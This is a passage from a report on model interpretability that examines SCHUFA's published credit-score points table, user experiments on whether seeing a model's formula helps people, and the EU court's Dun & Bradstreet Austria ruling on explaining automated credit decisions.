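| Support vector machine, curved boundary | Yes | Partial: simple bounds, often loose | Yes |
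| Decision tree, greedy | Yes | Yes, leaf by leaf | Partial: a definite tree, not always the best |
| Decision tree, optimal | Yes | Yes, leaf by leaf | Yes, if the search finishes, though several trees may tie |
| Nearest neighbours | Yes | Partial: easy around one case, hard for the whole range | Almost nothing to prove |

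## The SCHUFA credit score: a published formula in public use

The results in that table assume that whoever checks a model has full access to it. Credit applicants almost never do, but Germany has been a partial exception since 17 March 2026. On that day SCHUFA, the country's largest credit bureau, launched a new score, the sum of points for twelve criteria, and published how many points each criterion carries.

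SCHUFA is a private company that holds credit data on about 68 million people, nearly every adult in Germany. Banks, phone companies and online shops consult it to judge whether a customer is likely to pay. Its previous scoring method used about 250 attributes, according to Huertas in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, a guide from the law firm PwC Legal. Outsiders knew only some of them. Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg, a consumer advice centre, mentions a suspicion that even the number of someone's divorces and the make of their car might matter. Companies received one of six scores, depending on their industry, while consumers saw a separate "Basisscore" that did not match the ones creditors used.

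Everyone is now supposed to see the same score, which SCHUFA calls "the world's first completely transparent score for creditworthiness checks". SCHUFA promises that people can calculate it from their own data "without any statistical expertise". The company describes the change as voluntary, though it came after European court rulings that strengthened people's right to an explanation.

### Twelve criteria

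*Neuerungen bei der Schufa* (Jäger, 2026), a guide for the personal-finance site Biallo, reproduces the full list as it appeared on SCHUFA's website two days after the launch. The right-hand side of the table below applies the list to an invented tenant who has no debts and has just moved.

| Criterion | Possible points | The tenant | Her points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100–264 | None | 264 |
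| Age of oldest bank contract | 0–69 | Current account, ten years old | 49 |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0–81 | No credit card | 24 |
| Time at current address | 0–94 | Three months | 0 |
| Age of newest revolving credit line | 0–36 | None | 36 |
| Inquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards, past 12 months | 0–117 | None | 117 |
| Inquiries from outside banking, past 12 months | 0–99 | One, from an internet provider | 99 |
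| Instalment loans taken out, past 12 months | 0–66 | None | 66 |
| Longest remaining term of any instalment loan | 0–61 | No loan | 61 |
| Credit status (instalment loan open or repaid) | 0–19 | No loan | 9 |
| Real estate loan, or guarantee for one | 0–55 | None | 0 |
| Identity check on record | 0–38 | Yes | 38 |
| **Total** | **100–999** | | **763** |

The minimum points for the twelve criteria add up to 100 and the maximum points to 999. These are the ends of the scale SCHUFA has announced, so the sum cannot include a thirteenth criterion that adds points.

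Most of the criteria award points in steps. For time at the current address, SCHUFA gives nothing for the first seven months and then 6 points. The points rise each year to 63 at ten years, then to 75 at fifteen and 94 at twenty. A person who has just settled a payment default gets 100 points for that criterion, 135 a year later and 152 after two years. The record lasts three years, after which the points rise by 112 to the full 264.

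If a debt-collection company asks about someone, SCHUFA lowers that person's score for twelve months. The same page does not state by how many points, so readers cannot use it to calculate the score in these cases.

Some people get no score. If a person has a default that is still open, SCHUFA tells the company requesting the score only that the default exists. SCHUFA also calculates no score for minors, or for anyone without a bank contract whom it has had on record for less than six months. If it has had someone on record for longer but knows of no bank contract, it calculates a score and also warns the company that it has little information, which is not part of the sum.

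This is an additive model of the kind Côté and Côté recommend to insurers, but they also allow terms that depend on a pair of inputs, and SCHUFA's model has none. Its twelve criteria therefore do not interact in the statistical sense, although SCHUFA writes that "only the interaction of the twelve criteria makes them meaningful". Leaving an address after ten years lowers the score by 63 points, whether the person moves for a better job or because they can no longer pay the rent.

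This also makes it easy to prove things about everyone who has a score. Expatica, a guide for foreigners living in Germany, lists the score classes: "outstanding" from 776 points, "good" from 709, "acceptable" from 642 and "sufficient" below that. Payment defaults have the widest range of any criterion, at 164 points. Someone with the worst result there and the best everywhere else would score 835, so no single criterion can keep a person out of the top class. A newly settled default combined with three recent bank inquiries can, because together they leave at most 718 points. A person who has never had a loan or a credit card, and has not guaranteed anyone else's mortgage, can reach 877 at most.

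Readers can check some of SCHUFA's statements in the same way. According to SCHUFA, inquiries used to make up 40% of the score for banks and now make up around 20%. The two inquiry criteria are together worth at most 216 of 999 points, or 21.6%, so the new figure is about right, but readers can't check the old one this way.

### One change at a time

The tenant's 763 points put her in the "good" class, 13 points below the top class. Each row below starts from that score and changes one criterion.

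| Change | Points | New score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is still at her old address, after ten years | +63 | 826 | Outstanding |
| She guarantees a relative's mortgage | +55 | 818 | Outstanding |
| Her salary doubles | 0 | 763 | Good |
| A bank inquires about her for a second current account | −35 | 728 | Good |
| Two more inquiries come from outside banking | −59 | 704 | Acceptable |
| Three banks inquire about her, over several months | −117 | 646 | Acceptable |
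| She has just settled a payment default | −164 | 599 | Sufficient |

The move alone lowered her rating from "outstanding" to "good". Her rating could easily fall further, because people often need new contracts when they move. If an electricity supplier and a furniture shop also check her credit, it drops to "acceptable", unless the checks fall close together, since SCHUFA counts several inquiries within 28 days as one. She can't fully control this, because each company decides whether to make an inquiry, and the decision may depend on whether she is a new customer or how much she is spending.

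Decisions often affect more than one criterion. Suppose she applies for her first credit card. The application lowers her score by 35 points. Getting the card lowers it by another 24, because SCHUFA gives 24 points to people who have no credit card and none to people whose first card is less than six months old. Her score is now 704. A year later, if nothing else has changed and the inquiry no longer counts, she gets 23 points for the card and her score is 762, one point lower than if she had never applied. The card starts to improve her score only after that. She gets 59 points for it at five years and 81 at fifteen.

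Similarly, SCHUFA gives 18 points to people with no bank contract, because they have no account to overdraw, and none to people whose first contract is less than three months old. But opening an account usually involves an identity check, which adds 38 points.

The free SCHUFA account shows people their data and includes a tool that explains the score. The tenant can add up her score on paper, find the criterion that lowered it most and see when that criterion will improve. By the definitions earlier in the report, the score is simulatable and, with respect to its inputs, decomposable.

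### The company may be looking at another score

Her calculation is useful only if the company she is dealing with uses the new score. SCHUFA said that at the launch, around 25% of the companies that had used its industry scores were using the new one, including eight of its 100 largest score customers. It expected about 50%, including 25 of the 100 largest, by the end of 2026. Companies can keep using the old scores until the end of 2028, partly because banks generally have to notify their supervisor and get approval before they switch.

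So the tenant may arrive at a bank with a correct 763 and be turned down because of a score whose formula she has never seen. Christine Steffen of the consumer advice centre in North Rhine-Westphalia told Jäger that during the transition it is unclear which score a company is using and how that score came about. Anyone can follow the calculation of the new score, but only SCHUFA can do so for the old ones, and a customer can't tell from a refusal which kind was used.

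The two methods give most people similar results. According to SCHUFA figures reported by Huertas, 83% of consumers stay in the same score class, 9% move up and 8% move down, most commonly from "outstanding" to "good". If those shares held for all 68 million people on file, more than five million would move down.

### What the points do not contain

SCHUFA derived the points from a statistical analysis, about which it has published much less. Its explanations of the criteria do not describe the records it used, how it estimated the points or how often people with a given score fail to pay.

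Points tables for credit usually begin as a logistic regression. The modeller divides each input into bands, fits a weight for each band, multiplies all the weights by one constant and rounds the results. If SCHUFA did this, adding a given number of points always multiplies the odds of repayment by the same factor. Readers can't work out that factor from the points alone, because the modeller can choose any constant.

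If every 40 points doubled the odds, the 94 points for twenty years at one address would mean odds about five times as high as for an otherwise identical newcomer. If it took 80 points to double the odds, they would be only a little more than twice as high. The tenant would have 763 points in both cases, so she couldn't tell from her total which one applied. SCHUFA's old scores were percentages, which at least looked like probabilities. SCHUFA says it replaced them for the sake of clarity, and points are easier to add.

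Without the data and the method, outsiders can't check whether the training guarantee applies, because they can't tell whether the conditions for a unique solution held or whether SCHUFA adjusted the results by hand afterwards. Some adjustment would be unsurprising, because SCHUFA says it made sure that the criteria affect the score in ways everyone can easily understand, and an unconstrained fit doesn't always do that.

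Huertas passes on SCHUFA's assurance that the new score predicts well and that tests by its corporate customers confirmed this. Those customers have good reason to want an accurate score because they lose money when people don't pay. But a borrower needs a figure, not just an assurance, to know how much accuracy was lost in going from 250 attributes to twelve.

Public authorities can see more than borrowers can. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse supervises SCHUFA and, according to SCHUFA, has unrestricted access to its procedures where they concern data protection. This supervision need not include checking whether the predictions are accurate. The financial regulator, BaFin, told consumers in *Role of supervisors in the use of credit scores* (2019) that it neither supervised credit bureaus nor monitored their calculation systems.

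### Why moving house counts

The points also don't show why each criterion affects the score. SCHUFA justifies the address criterion in one sentence, saying "the statistics show" that people who have lived somewhere only a short time are more likely to get into payment difficulties. This may well be true, but it could be true for several reasons.

In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 recent movers moved because they had lost income, and 10% of those 200 later default. The other 800 moved for reasons such as a new job or a partner, and 2% of them default, the same rate as among people who stayed. In total, 36 of the 1,000 movers default, which is 3.6%, nearly twice the rate among those who stayed. A score with no information about income predicts better if it takes points from all movers, but four out of five of them then lose points for an added risk they don't have.

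The SCHUFA score does not use information about income. Nobody can tell from the 94 points whether the address criterion partly stands in for income or for something else that is missing, such as a separation. In Lipton's flu example, the weight on vaccination likewise depended on which other inputs the model had. Distinguishing between the possible explanations for the address criterion would require SCHUFA's data, and even those might not record why people moved.

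Some of SCHUFA's explanations go further. It treats an instalment loan as a burden that leaves less room for other spending, so the loan itself is a reason to expect trouble. A mortgage is a much bigger burden, yet it adds 55 points. SCHUFA explains that people with mortgages default less often because banks check them especially thoroughly and usually lend only to those whose finances are stable. The mortgage is therefore evidence that a bank was satisfied with the person's finances. Someone who paid cash for a flat doesn't get these points, although they may be the safer customer.

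The distinction matters because SCHUFA wants people to act on the points. Huertas lists "influenceability" among the principles behind the score, and SCHUFA advises people to keep financial products for a long time, take one large loan instead of several small ones and make their applications close together. Following this advice will raise a score, but it may not make anyone more likely to pay, and keeping a credit card for longer probably doesn't. SCHUFA presumably estimated the points from data on people who had never seen the table. If large numbers of customers start keeping old cards just to gain 81 points, the age of a card will become a weaker sign of how someone handles money, and SCHUFA will have to estimate the points again.

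### What people could not follow

Consumer advice centres received complaints as soon as the score was released. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), published on 18 June by the centres' federation, vzbv, is a qualitative analysis of cases from March to May that advisers had written up because they were striking. The cases show what kinds of things people failed to understand, but vzbv warns that they allow no conclusion about how common such problems are, either among people seeking advice or in the population.

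The table explains some of the scores people complained about. One man had no debts and more than 300,000 euros at his disposal, but a score of only 695. Savings are not among the twelve criteria, so his money could not raise his score. He could still reasonably object that this is a bad way to judge whether someone will pay.

Other people wanted to know why their score had fallen at the changeover when nothing in their finances had changed. One complained of moving up under the old system and dropping sharply a day later under the new one. The published points can't explain such a fall, because it is the difference between two scores and the formula for the earlier one is still secret. The two scores also use different scales, and Huertas notes that an old score of 98.5% does not correspond to 985 points. Later changes should be easier to explain, because any change from one quarter to the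 next is exactly the sum of twelve point differences. vzbv reports that people who asked SCHUFA about their own case during the changeover sometimes got only general information and sometimes no reply.

The complaints about moving are different. Someone in Hesse asked, "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" This person evidently knew that the address counted, so the disclosure had worked. But they still lacked a reason that applied to them individually, as SCHUFA's reason applies to a group.

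People also objected to losing points for switching to a cheaper bank or phone contract, which they considered sensible. This happens partly because data protection rules can prevent SCHUFA from counting contracts indefinitely after they end, so a reliable payer who switches may lose credit for the earlier years. According to vzbv, SCHUFA says in its published response to the most frequent criticisms that it is working on solutions.

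A 22-year-old in Saxony complained that the score treated the normal circumstances of his age as risks. SCHUFA does not use age as a criterion, but three of its twelve criteria give full points only after fifteen or twenty years, and a 22-year-old can hardly have a twenty-year-old bank contract. According to Jäger, SCHUFA replied that two thirds of people aged 18 to 25 have a "good" or "outstanding" score and that scores can improve quickly. The points make this plausible. A debt-free 22-year-old with a four-year-old current account, no credit card, eight months at the current address and no other marks against them would score 743. That is "good" but 33 points short of the top class, and they could do little except wait to close the gap.

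In the study's most troubling case, a man in Lower Saxony found that SCHUFA had the wrong age for his address, an input worth up to 94 points. SCHUFA would correct it only if he paid for and submitted a certificate of registration, and it did not tell him where its data came from. The open formula did what Lipton asked of an explanation, because it let the man see that something was wrong and roughly how many points he was losing. But getting the error corrected depended on SCHUFA's procedures, which the formula does not improve.

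Few people may check their scores. *SCHUFA-Score* (Fiedler, 2026), an article in a trade publication, reports a survey by the comparison portal Verivox in which only about one person in ten had a mostly correct idea of how SCHUFA assesses creditworthiness. On average, people got more than half of the survey's statements wrong. Many believed that a high income or savings would improve their score, and few knew that a mortgage can. Most had never looked up their score. Verivox earns money by brokering loans and bank accounts, so it benefits when people worry about their credit and start comparing offers. Fiedler gives no sample size or interview dates, so "one in ten" is a rough figure.

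Professionals also get the score's criteria wrong. The twelve criteria listed in Huertas include the consumer's age and number of phone contracts, neither of which is on SCHUFA's list.

Fiedler wrote on 18 March, one day after the launch, so the people Verivox surveyed had formed their ideas while SCHUFA's formulas were still secret. Their mistakes are not evidence of whether a public points table helps.

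## Experiments that show lay people a model's formula

Everyone got SCHUFA's table of points at the same time, so complaints about the score show what some people failed to understand, but not whether publishing the points helped. An experiment can test whether seeing a formula helps by showing it to a randomly chosen group and hiding it from the other participants.

Researchers have used these experiments to measure whether people can predict a model's output, how much they rely on it, and whether they can notice when it is badly wrong. Someone can do one of these without the others. For example, a customer who knows that a courier allows four minutes per kilometre can predict the 40-minute estimate for a 10 km trip and plan around it without asking whether a van can travel that fast in rush hour.

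### Apartment prices with a visible or hidden formula

The largest set of experiments comes from Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total, and registered their hypotheses before collecting the data. The participants, Americans who do small online jobs on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, with help from a linear regression model.

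Everyone saw eight facts about each apartment. One version of the model used only two of them:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

For an apartment with two bathrooms and 1,240 square feet, this formula gives $1.68 million, and the apartment sold for $1.7 million. The other version used all eight facts, including the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway, but kept the same weights for bathrooms and floor area. The researchers picked typical apartments for which both versions gave the same price to the nearest $100,000, so the groups differed only in how the model was presented.

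The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Four groups got the two-feature or the eight-feature model, with its weights either visible or hidden, and a fifth group got no model. Participants practised on ten apartments, where they saw the actual price and, if they had a model, its prediction. So even people who couldn't see the weights could learn something about how the model behaved. All participants then priced twelve new apartments. For each one, people with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the sale price.

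### Predicting the output

As the researchers expected, people who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's price. The paper's test statistics imply that their average error was smaller than the other model groups' by about 0.9 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's results spread), which is a large difference. In the second experiment, the researchers recruited 750 new participants and divided the prices by ten to resemble those in the rest of the country. The difference was then about 1.0 standard deviations.

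The same statistics imply that people who saw all eight weights were slightly worse at predicting the model than people who got the same model with its weights hidden, by about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second. A sum of eight terms can be explained mathematically as fully as a sum of two, but few people are likely to do eight multiplications per apartment for a flat payment of $2.50.

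Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, studied what makes a formula hard to work with. They collected 2,672 answers from 334 people to multiple-choice questions about randomly generated formulas. Some questions asked for an output, such as the value of

(5x₁ + 1) / cos(x₂ − 3.14)

when x₁ = 8 and x₂ = 6.28. The top is 41 and the cosine is almost exactly −1, so the answer is about −41. Other questions asked how a formula behaves over a range. One was whether 5√sin(x − 3.14) is bounded and always defined as x goes from −1 to 1. It is bounded, but it is undefined for positive x, because the sine is then negative and has no real square root. These two kinds of question are small versions of the tests of open calculation and analysis over all inputs, with a person doing the work.

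The researchers multiplied the share of correct answers by how confident people were, and fitted a formula to the result:

score = 79.1 − 0.2 × size − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × direct nestings of one non-arithmetic operation in another.

The kind of operation affects the score much more than the formula's size does. Size counts every variable, constant and operation, so adding one more variable to a sum lowers the score by 0.9 points, while taking the cosine of something lowers it by 4.1.

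That doesn't quite match the apartment results, perhaps because the respondents were so different. Virgolin and colleagues recruited students and staff at their own institutions, and people from Twitter and a Reddit forum for casual mathematics. They also based their formula on only 73 groups of answers, and it accounts for about half the variation between them. Because they pooled the two kinds of question, we can't tell from their formula whether people who can calculate a model's output can also say how the model behaves in general.

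Most of the experiments since 2025 have used curves, rules or examples instead of a written formula. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 340 people to predict how a small neural network would classify wines or mushrooms. The participants saw weights, rules in the form of a decision tree, or both. These explanations only approximated the network, so someone could apply one perfectly and still get the network's answer wrong. Neither form was better overall. Weights helped more with the wines, where the output changed roughly in proportion to the inputs, and rules helped more with the mushrooms, where it did not. Participants also found rules harder to apply from memory than with the tree in front of them, but they did not find weights harder to apply from memory.

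The participants did worse when they had to change one input so that the network would give the opposite answer, which requires working backwards. Under the early-warning rule "three times V1 plus twice V2; below 10, predict a fail", a student with V1 = 1 and V2 = 2 scores 7, so the rule predicts a fail. That is quick to check. Finding how far V2 would have to rise to change the prediction means solving 3 + 2 × V2 = 10, which gives 3.5. Someone refused a loan often needs to know what change would reverse the decision, so a test of whether people can predict outputs may overstate how much a formula helps them.

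People can also predict a model's output without seeing any formula. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed 1,250 people feeds of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, without explaining how the algorithm worked. The participants then predicted which of two new posts it would rank higher. They did well, even when the algorithm ran on a large language model, if it followed a single familiar concept and applied it much as they would. If any of these conditions failed, they did little better than guessing, even when the algorithm only counted terms.

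Correctly predicting a model's output is therefore weak evidence that someone understands the calculation behind it. A person may correctly guess that a language model will class a post as political because they would do the same. When the model disagrees with them, they have nothing to inspect to find out why.

### The doctors behind a much-quoted figure

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues cite a study in which 10% of answers were correct with probabilities and 46% with natural frequencies, and they describe its subjects as users of a model's results. The study, *Using natural frequencies to improve diagnostic inferences* (Hoffrage and Gigerenzer, 1998), tested 48 doctors in Munich and Düsseldorf and involved no regression model. *How to Improve the Diagnostic Inferences of Medical Experts* (Hoffrage and Gigerenzer, 2004) adds that the doctors had practised for 14 years on average.

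The doctors had to work out how likely a patient with a positive test was to have a disease. In one problem, 0.3% of people have colorectal cancer, the test detects half of all cases, and 3% of people without cancer also test positive. The answer is

(0.003 × 0.5) / (0.003 × 0.5 + 0.997 × 0.03) = 0.048.

In natural frequencies, 30 of every 10,000 people have the cancer, and 15 of them test positive. Of the other 9,970, 300 also test positive. So 15 of the 315 people with a positive test have cancer, which is again 4.8%. An answer counted as correct if it was within five percentage points of the right one and the doctor's notes or interview showed that it came from sound reasoning. One clinic director, who had failed two problems stated in probabilities, said "But that's so easy" after seeing this one in frequencies.

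Lay people show a similar pattern, although most of their answers were wrong even with natural frequencies. In an earlier study by the same researchers, students from various fields reasoned correctly in 16% of cases with probabilities and 46% with natural frequencies. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* reports 7% and 45% for medical students. The usual gain may be smaller, since a meta-analysis of 35 studies, cited in *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*, found about 4% and 24% correct.

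The studies are better evidence about explanations that leave part of the calculation to the reader. They don't show that nine in ten people misread the output of a logistic regression, because the doctors had to combine three numbers, while a borrower whose risk of default is 3% only has to read one.

### Relying on the output

On the ten typical apartments, the two-feature model's predictions differed from the sale price by about $178,000 on average. People with a model did better than people without one, but they would have done even better by copying its predicted price. A presentation that made people follow the model more closely would therefore have improved their estimates.

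Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues expected the short, visible formula to have this effect. But how far people's estimates were from the model's price did not differ significantly between those who saw the formula and those who used the eight-feature model with its weights hidden. The experiment was designed to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so it could have missed a smaller one. People who saw the short formula did report slightly more confidence in the model's prices.

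For the third experiment, with 1,000 new participants, the researchers used a more direct measure called weight of advice:

|final estimate − first estimate| / |model's price − first estimate|.

If someone first estimates $900,000, learns that the model predicts $1.3 million and settles on $1.1 million, the weight is 0.5. The researchers again found no significant difference between the two groups. It also didn't matter whether they attributed the hidden model's prices to a model or to a "Human Expert".

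Comparing everyone who saw the model's weights with everyone who didn't is no more conclusive. The paper's analysis tables imply that people who saw the weights made predictions slightly further from the model's in the first experiment and slightly closer in the third.

A later experiment let people choose whether to use the model. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time. An additive model was available, and about half the participants saw its curves, one for each input. Of the 180 who had to decide in advance whether to use it, 63.9% of those who had seen the curves chose the model, compared with 60.2% of the others. The difference was not significant, but with so few people the result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 11 percentage points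 to a rise of about 18. People who saw the curves were off by an average of 109 bicycles and the others by 116, also not a significant difference.

Giving people some control over the result clearly changed their choices. When they could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bicycles, 73.9% chose the model, compared with 51.1% of those who had to accept its predictions unchanged. A company may therefore win more acceptance for its model by letting customers adjust the output than by explaining it. But acceptance is a poor measure of understanding, since it can rise without anyone learning how the model works.

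### Noticing when the model is wrong

The apartment model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however small the apartment. The two-feature model priced one test apartment, with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet, at $1.19 million, but it had sold for $649,000. The researchers also invented an even more unusual apartment, with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula gives a price of $1.516 million, including $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms.

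For both apartments, people with a model gave higher estimates than people without one. On the invented apartment, people who saw the model's weights stayed closer to its inflated price than people who used the model without seeing them, by roughly $37,000 in the first experiment. The table gives this effect for each experiment in standard deviations, calculated from the paper's test statistics.

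| Experiment | People compared | Procedure | How much less people departed from the model's price if they saw its weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 998 | Guess the model's price, see it, then estimate | 0.19 |
| Second | 598 | The same, with prices divided by ten | 0.34 |
| Third | 802 | Estimate before hearing of the model, then revise | 0.01 (not significant) |
| Fourth, no warning | 397 | See the model's price, then estimate | 0.37 |
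| Fourth, with warning | 403 | The same, with a note that the layout is unusual | 0.00 (not significant) |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose two explanations. One is information overload, meaning that people occupied with the weights may not notice that an apartment is odd. The other is anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to stay near a number already in view. In the first two experiments, people gave their own estimate while their guess of the model's price was still on the screen. Those who could see the two-feature formula could work out that it would give about $1.5 million, so they had a very high number in front of them. Those who couldn't see the weights tended to guess lower, apparently because they assumed the model would account for the odd layout.

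This would explain the third experiment, in which people had already considered each apartment and saw their own first estimate when they revised it. The fourth experiment, with 800 people and only the two-feature model, did not ask people to guess the model's price. Seeing the weights still had a harmful effect, so anchoring on that guess cannot fully explain it. When a note in red pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, the effect disappeared for this apartment. For an even more unusual apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, the effect shrank from 0.35 to 0.16 and was no longer significant.

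Overload fits these results, but the experiments don't establish it. A warning about the layout would help whatever the reason people had failed to account for it. Two weights and a constant are not much information. If the amount of information were the problem, eight visible weights should have done clearly more harm than two, and the first two experiments found no significant sign of that. The formula may also have given people a reason to accept the price. At $350,000 each, three bathrooms come to more than a million dollars, and someone who has just followed that arithmetic may be less inclined to doubt the result.

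The researchers themselves used the formula to find the flaw. They saw the large weight on bathrooms and designed apartments to exploit it, which they say would have been harder with a black box. A formula can therefore help people look for faults in a model even if it hinders them when they are pricing apartments. The researchers suggest that systems should flag unusual cases, ask people for their own estimate first and show the model's workings only when someone wants to see them.

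People can do better when they know a model has faults and have time to look for them. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, deliberately trained a bicycle-rental model on too little data, so that it made errors such as predicting more rentals in high winds. They told 42 participants that the model was imperfect, showed them its curves and gave them feedback on sixteen practice cases. In the test afterwards, the participants' average error was 99 bicycles, and the model's was 121.

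This doesn't show that the curves helped, because everyone saw them. Feedback and common sense about cycling in the wind may have been enough, and combining your own guess with a model's often reduces errors even if you don't know where the model fails. The study's multiple-choice questions are more informative. Participants correctly answered 48% of the questions about how the model behaved (guessing would give 20%) and 33% of those about where its errors were largest (guessing would give 17%). Assuming they guessed at random whenever they didn't know an answer, they knew about a third of the answers about its behaviour and a fifth of those about its errors.

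Kruschel and colleagues let half the participants question a chatbot about the model and gave the rest a fixed list of questions and answers. They found no difference in performance between the groups, but neither group used the help much, and with only 42 people, the study could have detected only a large difference.

### Crowd workers and loan applicants

In the apartment and bicycle studies, participants used a model to make estimates about things that didn't affect them, much as a bank employee uses a score to decide on a loan application. The finding that a visible formula can make errors harder to notice therefore applies most directly to such employees, who have little time for each case. None of the experiments put participants in the position of someone who has been refused a loan.

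A mortgage applicant has only their own case to understand and a strong reason to study it. Participants in these experiments had less at stake. Those in the apartment study got the same payment however accurate they were, and the bicycle studies paid bonuses of up to £5 and £8, which is very little compared with a mortgage. With higher stakes, people would probably read more carefully, but they would still need to learn how to work backwards from a formula.

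The errors also differ. The apartment model applied a bad formula to correct facts, and the participants knew nothing about the apartments beyond what was on the screen. Applicants often know the facts better than the lender does. The man in Lower Saxony whose address record was wrong only had to check it against his real address, without judging SCHUFA's formula. A list of inputs may be more useful for that than the weights.

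To contest a decision, a person must also decide that an error is worth pursuing, find evidence and persuade someone to act on it. Researchers could test this by giving people a realistic credit file about themselves with one false entry, showing half of them the points table, and counting how many in each group find the entry and get it corrected.

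## Court rulings on whether a formula is an explanation

People in the EU who want to contest an automated refusal have a legal right to an explanation. On 27 February 2025, the EU's highest court ruled that providing a complex formula is not enough. The case, C-203/22 *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, began with a phone contract for €10 a month.

### The refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator turned down a customer, known in the case as CK, because her credit standing was supposedly too low. The operator relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), a credit agency. CK asked for the "meaningful information about the logic involved" to which the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people in her position.

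According to datenrecht.ch, a Swiss legal site that discusses the judgment, D&B gave CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. It also maintained that its rating showed she was an especially good credit risk. The Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022), the Vienna administrative court that later referred the case to the EU court, thought this rating obviously contradicted the operator's refusal and that D&B's information was very probably false.

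Even if D&B was telling the truth about using equal weights, that would have explained little. Suppose a score is the average of three numbers, one each for age, address and sex. The weights are equal, but nobody can work out the average without knowing what number the agency gives to a particular street.

CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered D&B to explain. D&B appealed. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that D&B had broken the GDPR, and gave it two weeks either to explain the logic or to justify why it couldn't. D&B supplied nothing more. CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, but the city refused because it thought D&B had already said enough. The Vienna Administrative Court held that the city had no power to reconsider the ruling, so the court had to write the enforcement order itself. Under Austrian law, such an order must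 state exactly what the company has to do, so the court asked a university professor what D&B would have to disclose.

The professor answered that CK would need the formula in simple mathematical form and the number D&B had assigned to each fact about her, so that she could insert the numbers and get her actual rating. She would also need the lowest and highest possible numbers for each fact and the nearest points at which her own number would change. For example, if D&B gave her 12 points for being 34, she should learn that the range runs from 0 to 20 and that the next step comes at 40.

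The professor also wanted proof that the formula was the one D&B had actually used. The professor said D&B should list at least 100 ratings that it had produced with the same calculation around the same time and document each in the same way, or let the court pick at least 25 of them. If doubts remained, an expert should get access to D&B's systems.

Other people's ratings would help CK check whether D&B had shown her the real weights. If she knows five numbers about herself and her total, infinitely many sets of five weights will produce that total, and D&B could show her any of them. An invented set would almost certainly fail when tested on a hundred other people. But those people's ratings are their personal data, and D&B said its algorithm was a trade secret. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how to deal with both problems, and how much CK had a right to know.

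### The Court of Justice's answer

recent-ecl's *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a post on a European consumer law blog, sets out the reasoning in three steps. The Court began with the wording. "Meaningful" has somewhat different senses in the GDPR's different languages, and the Court treated these as complementary. It concluded that the right covers all relevant information about how an automated process gets from personal data to a particular result. It then looked at related provisions, which require companies to give information in a concise, intelligible and easily accessible form. Finally it considered the purpose of the right. People need the information so that they can use their other rights under the GDPR, which include giving their point of view and contesting the decision.

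The Court concluded that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, not just a general account of credit scoring. She must be able to understand which of her data D&B used and how.

The Court also ruled that a company can't comply just by handing over a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step of the process in detail. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the press release on the case from the Court of Justice of the European Union, says that merely communicating an algorithm is not "a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation". Either disclosure could pass a test of whether the calculation is open, but the Court applied something close to a test of whether the user understands it. The Court added that a company must still explain a complicated process, so a lender can't avoid this duty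 by choosing a model its customers can't follow.

As an alternative, the Court suggested telling people how far different data would have changed the result. Imagine an agency that starts everyone at 40 points, adds 5 for each year at the current address, and subtracts 20 for each unpaid bill and 15 for living in a district with many defaults. A phone company accepts customers with 30 points or more. An applicant with two years at her address, one unpaid bill and a home in such a district has

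40 + 10 − 20 − 15 = 15 points.

The agency could tell her that without the unpaid bill she would have had 35 points and got the contract. She can understand that without seeing the formula. If she has paid the bill, she also knows what to contest.

Commentators have made this suggestion sound firmer than it is. The recent-ecl post lists it among the things a company must explain. Langenbucher and Bauer, in *Explaining Credit Scores*, a post on a New York University law blog, quote the Court as holding that such information "will be transparent enough". According to the press release, it only "could in particular be appropriate". The Vienna court could therefore accept such an explanation or decide that CK needs more.

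The Court ruled that merely communicating a complex formula is not enough. It did not have to decide whether a short formula, or one that comes with an explanation, would be enough, and D&B had not offered CK any formula. A table like SCHUFA's, which people can add up themselves, may well come closer to what the Court requires, although a customer would still need to know which of her data went into it.

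The Court held that if a company considers the information a trade secret, or if the information includes other people's data, the company must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see. The Court also held that the GDPR does not allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret. The Austrian law had not been repealed when datenschutz notizen, a German privacy blog, discussed the ruling, but Austrian authorities and courts may no longer apply it.

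### Austria after the ruling

The Court of Justice interprets EU law and leaves the dispute to national judges, so the Vienna court again had to decide what D&B must tell CK. Austrian decisions have since shaped the right, but in cases concerning other people.

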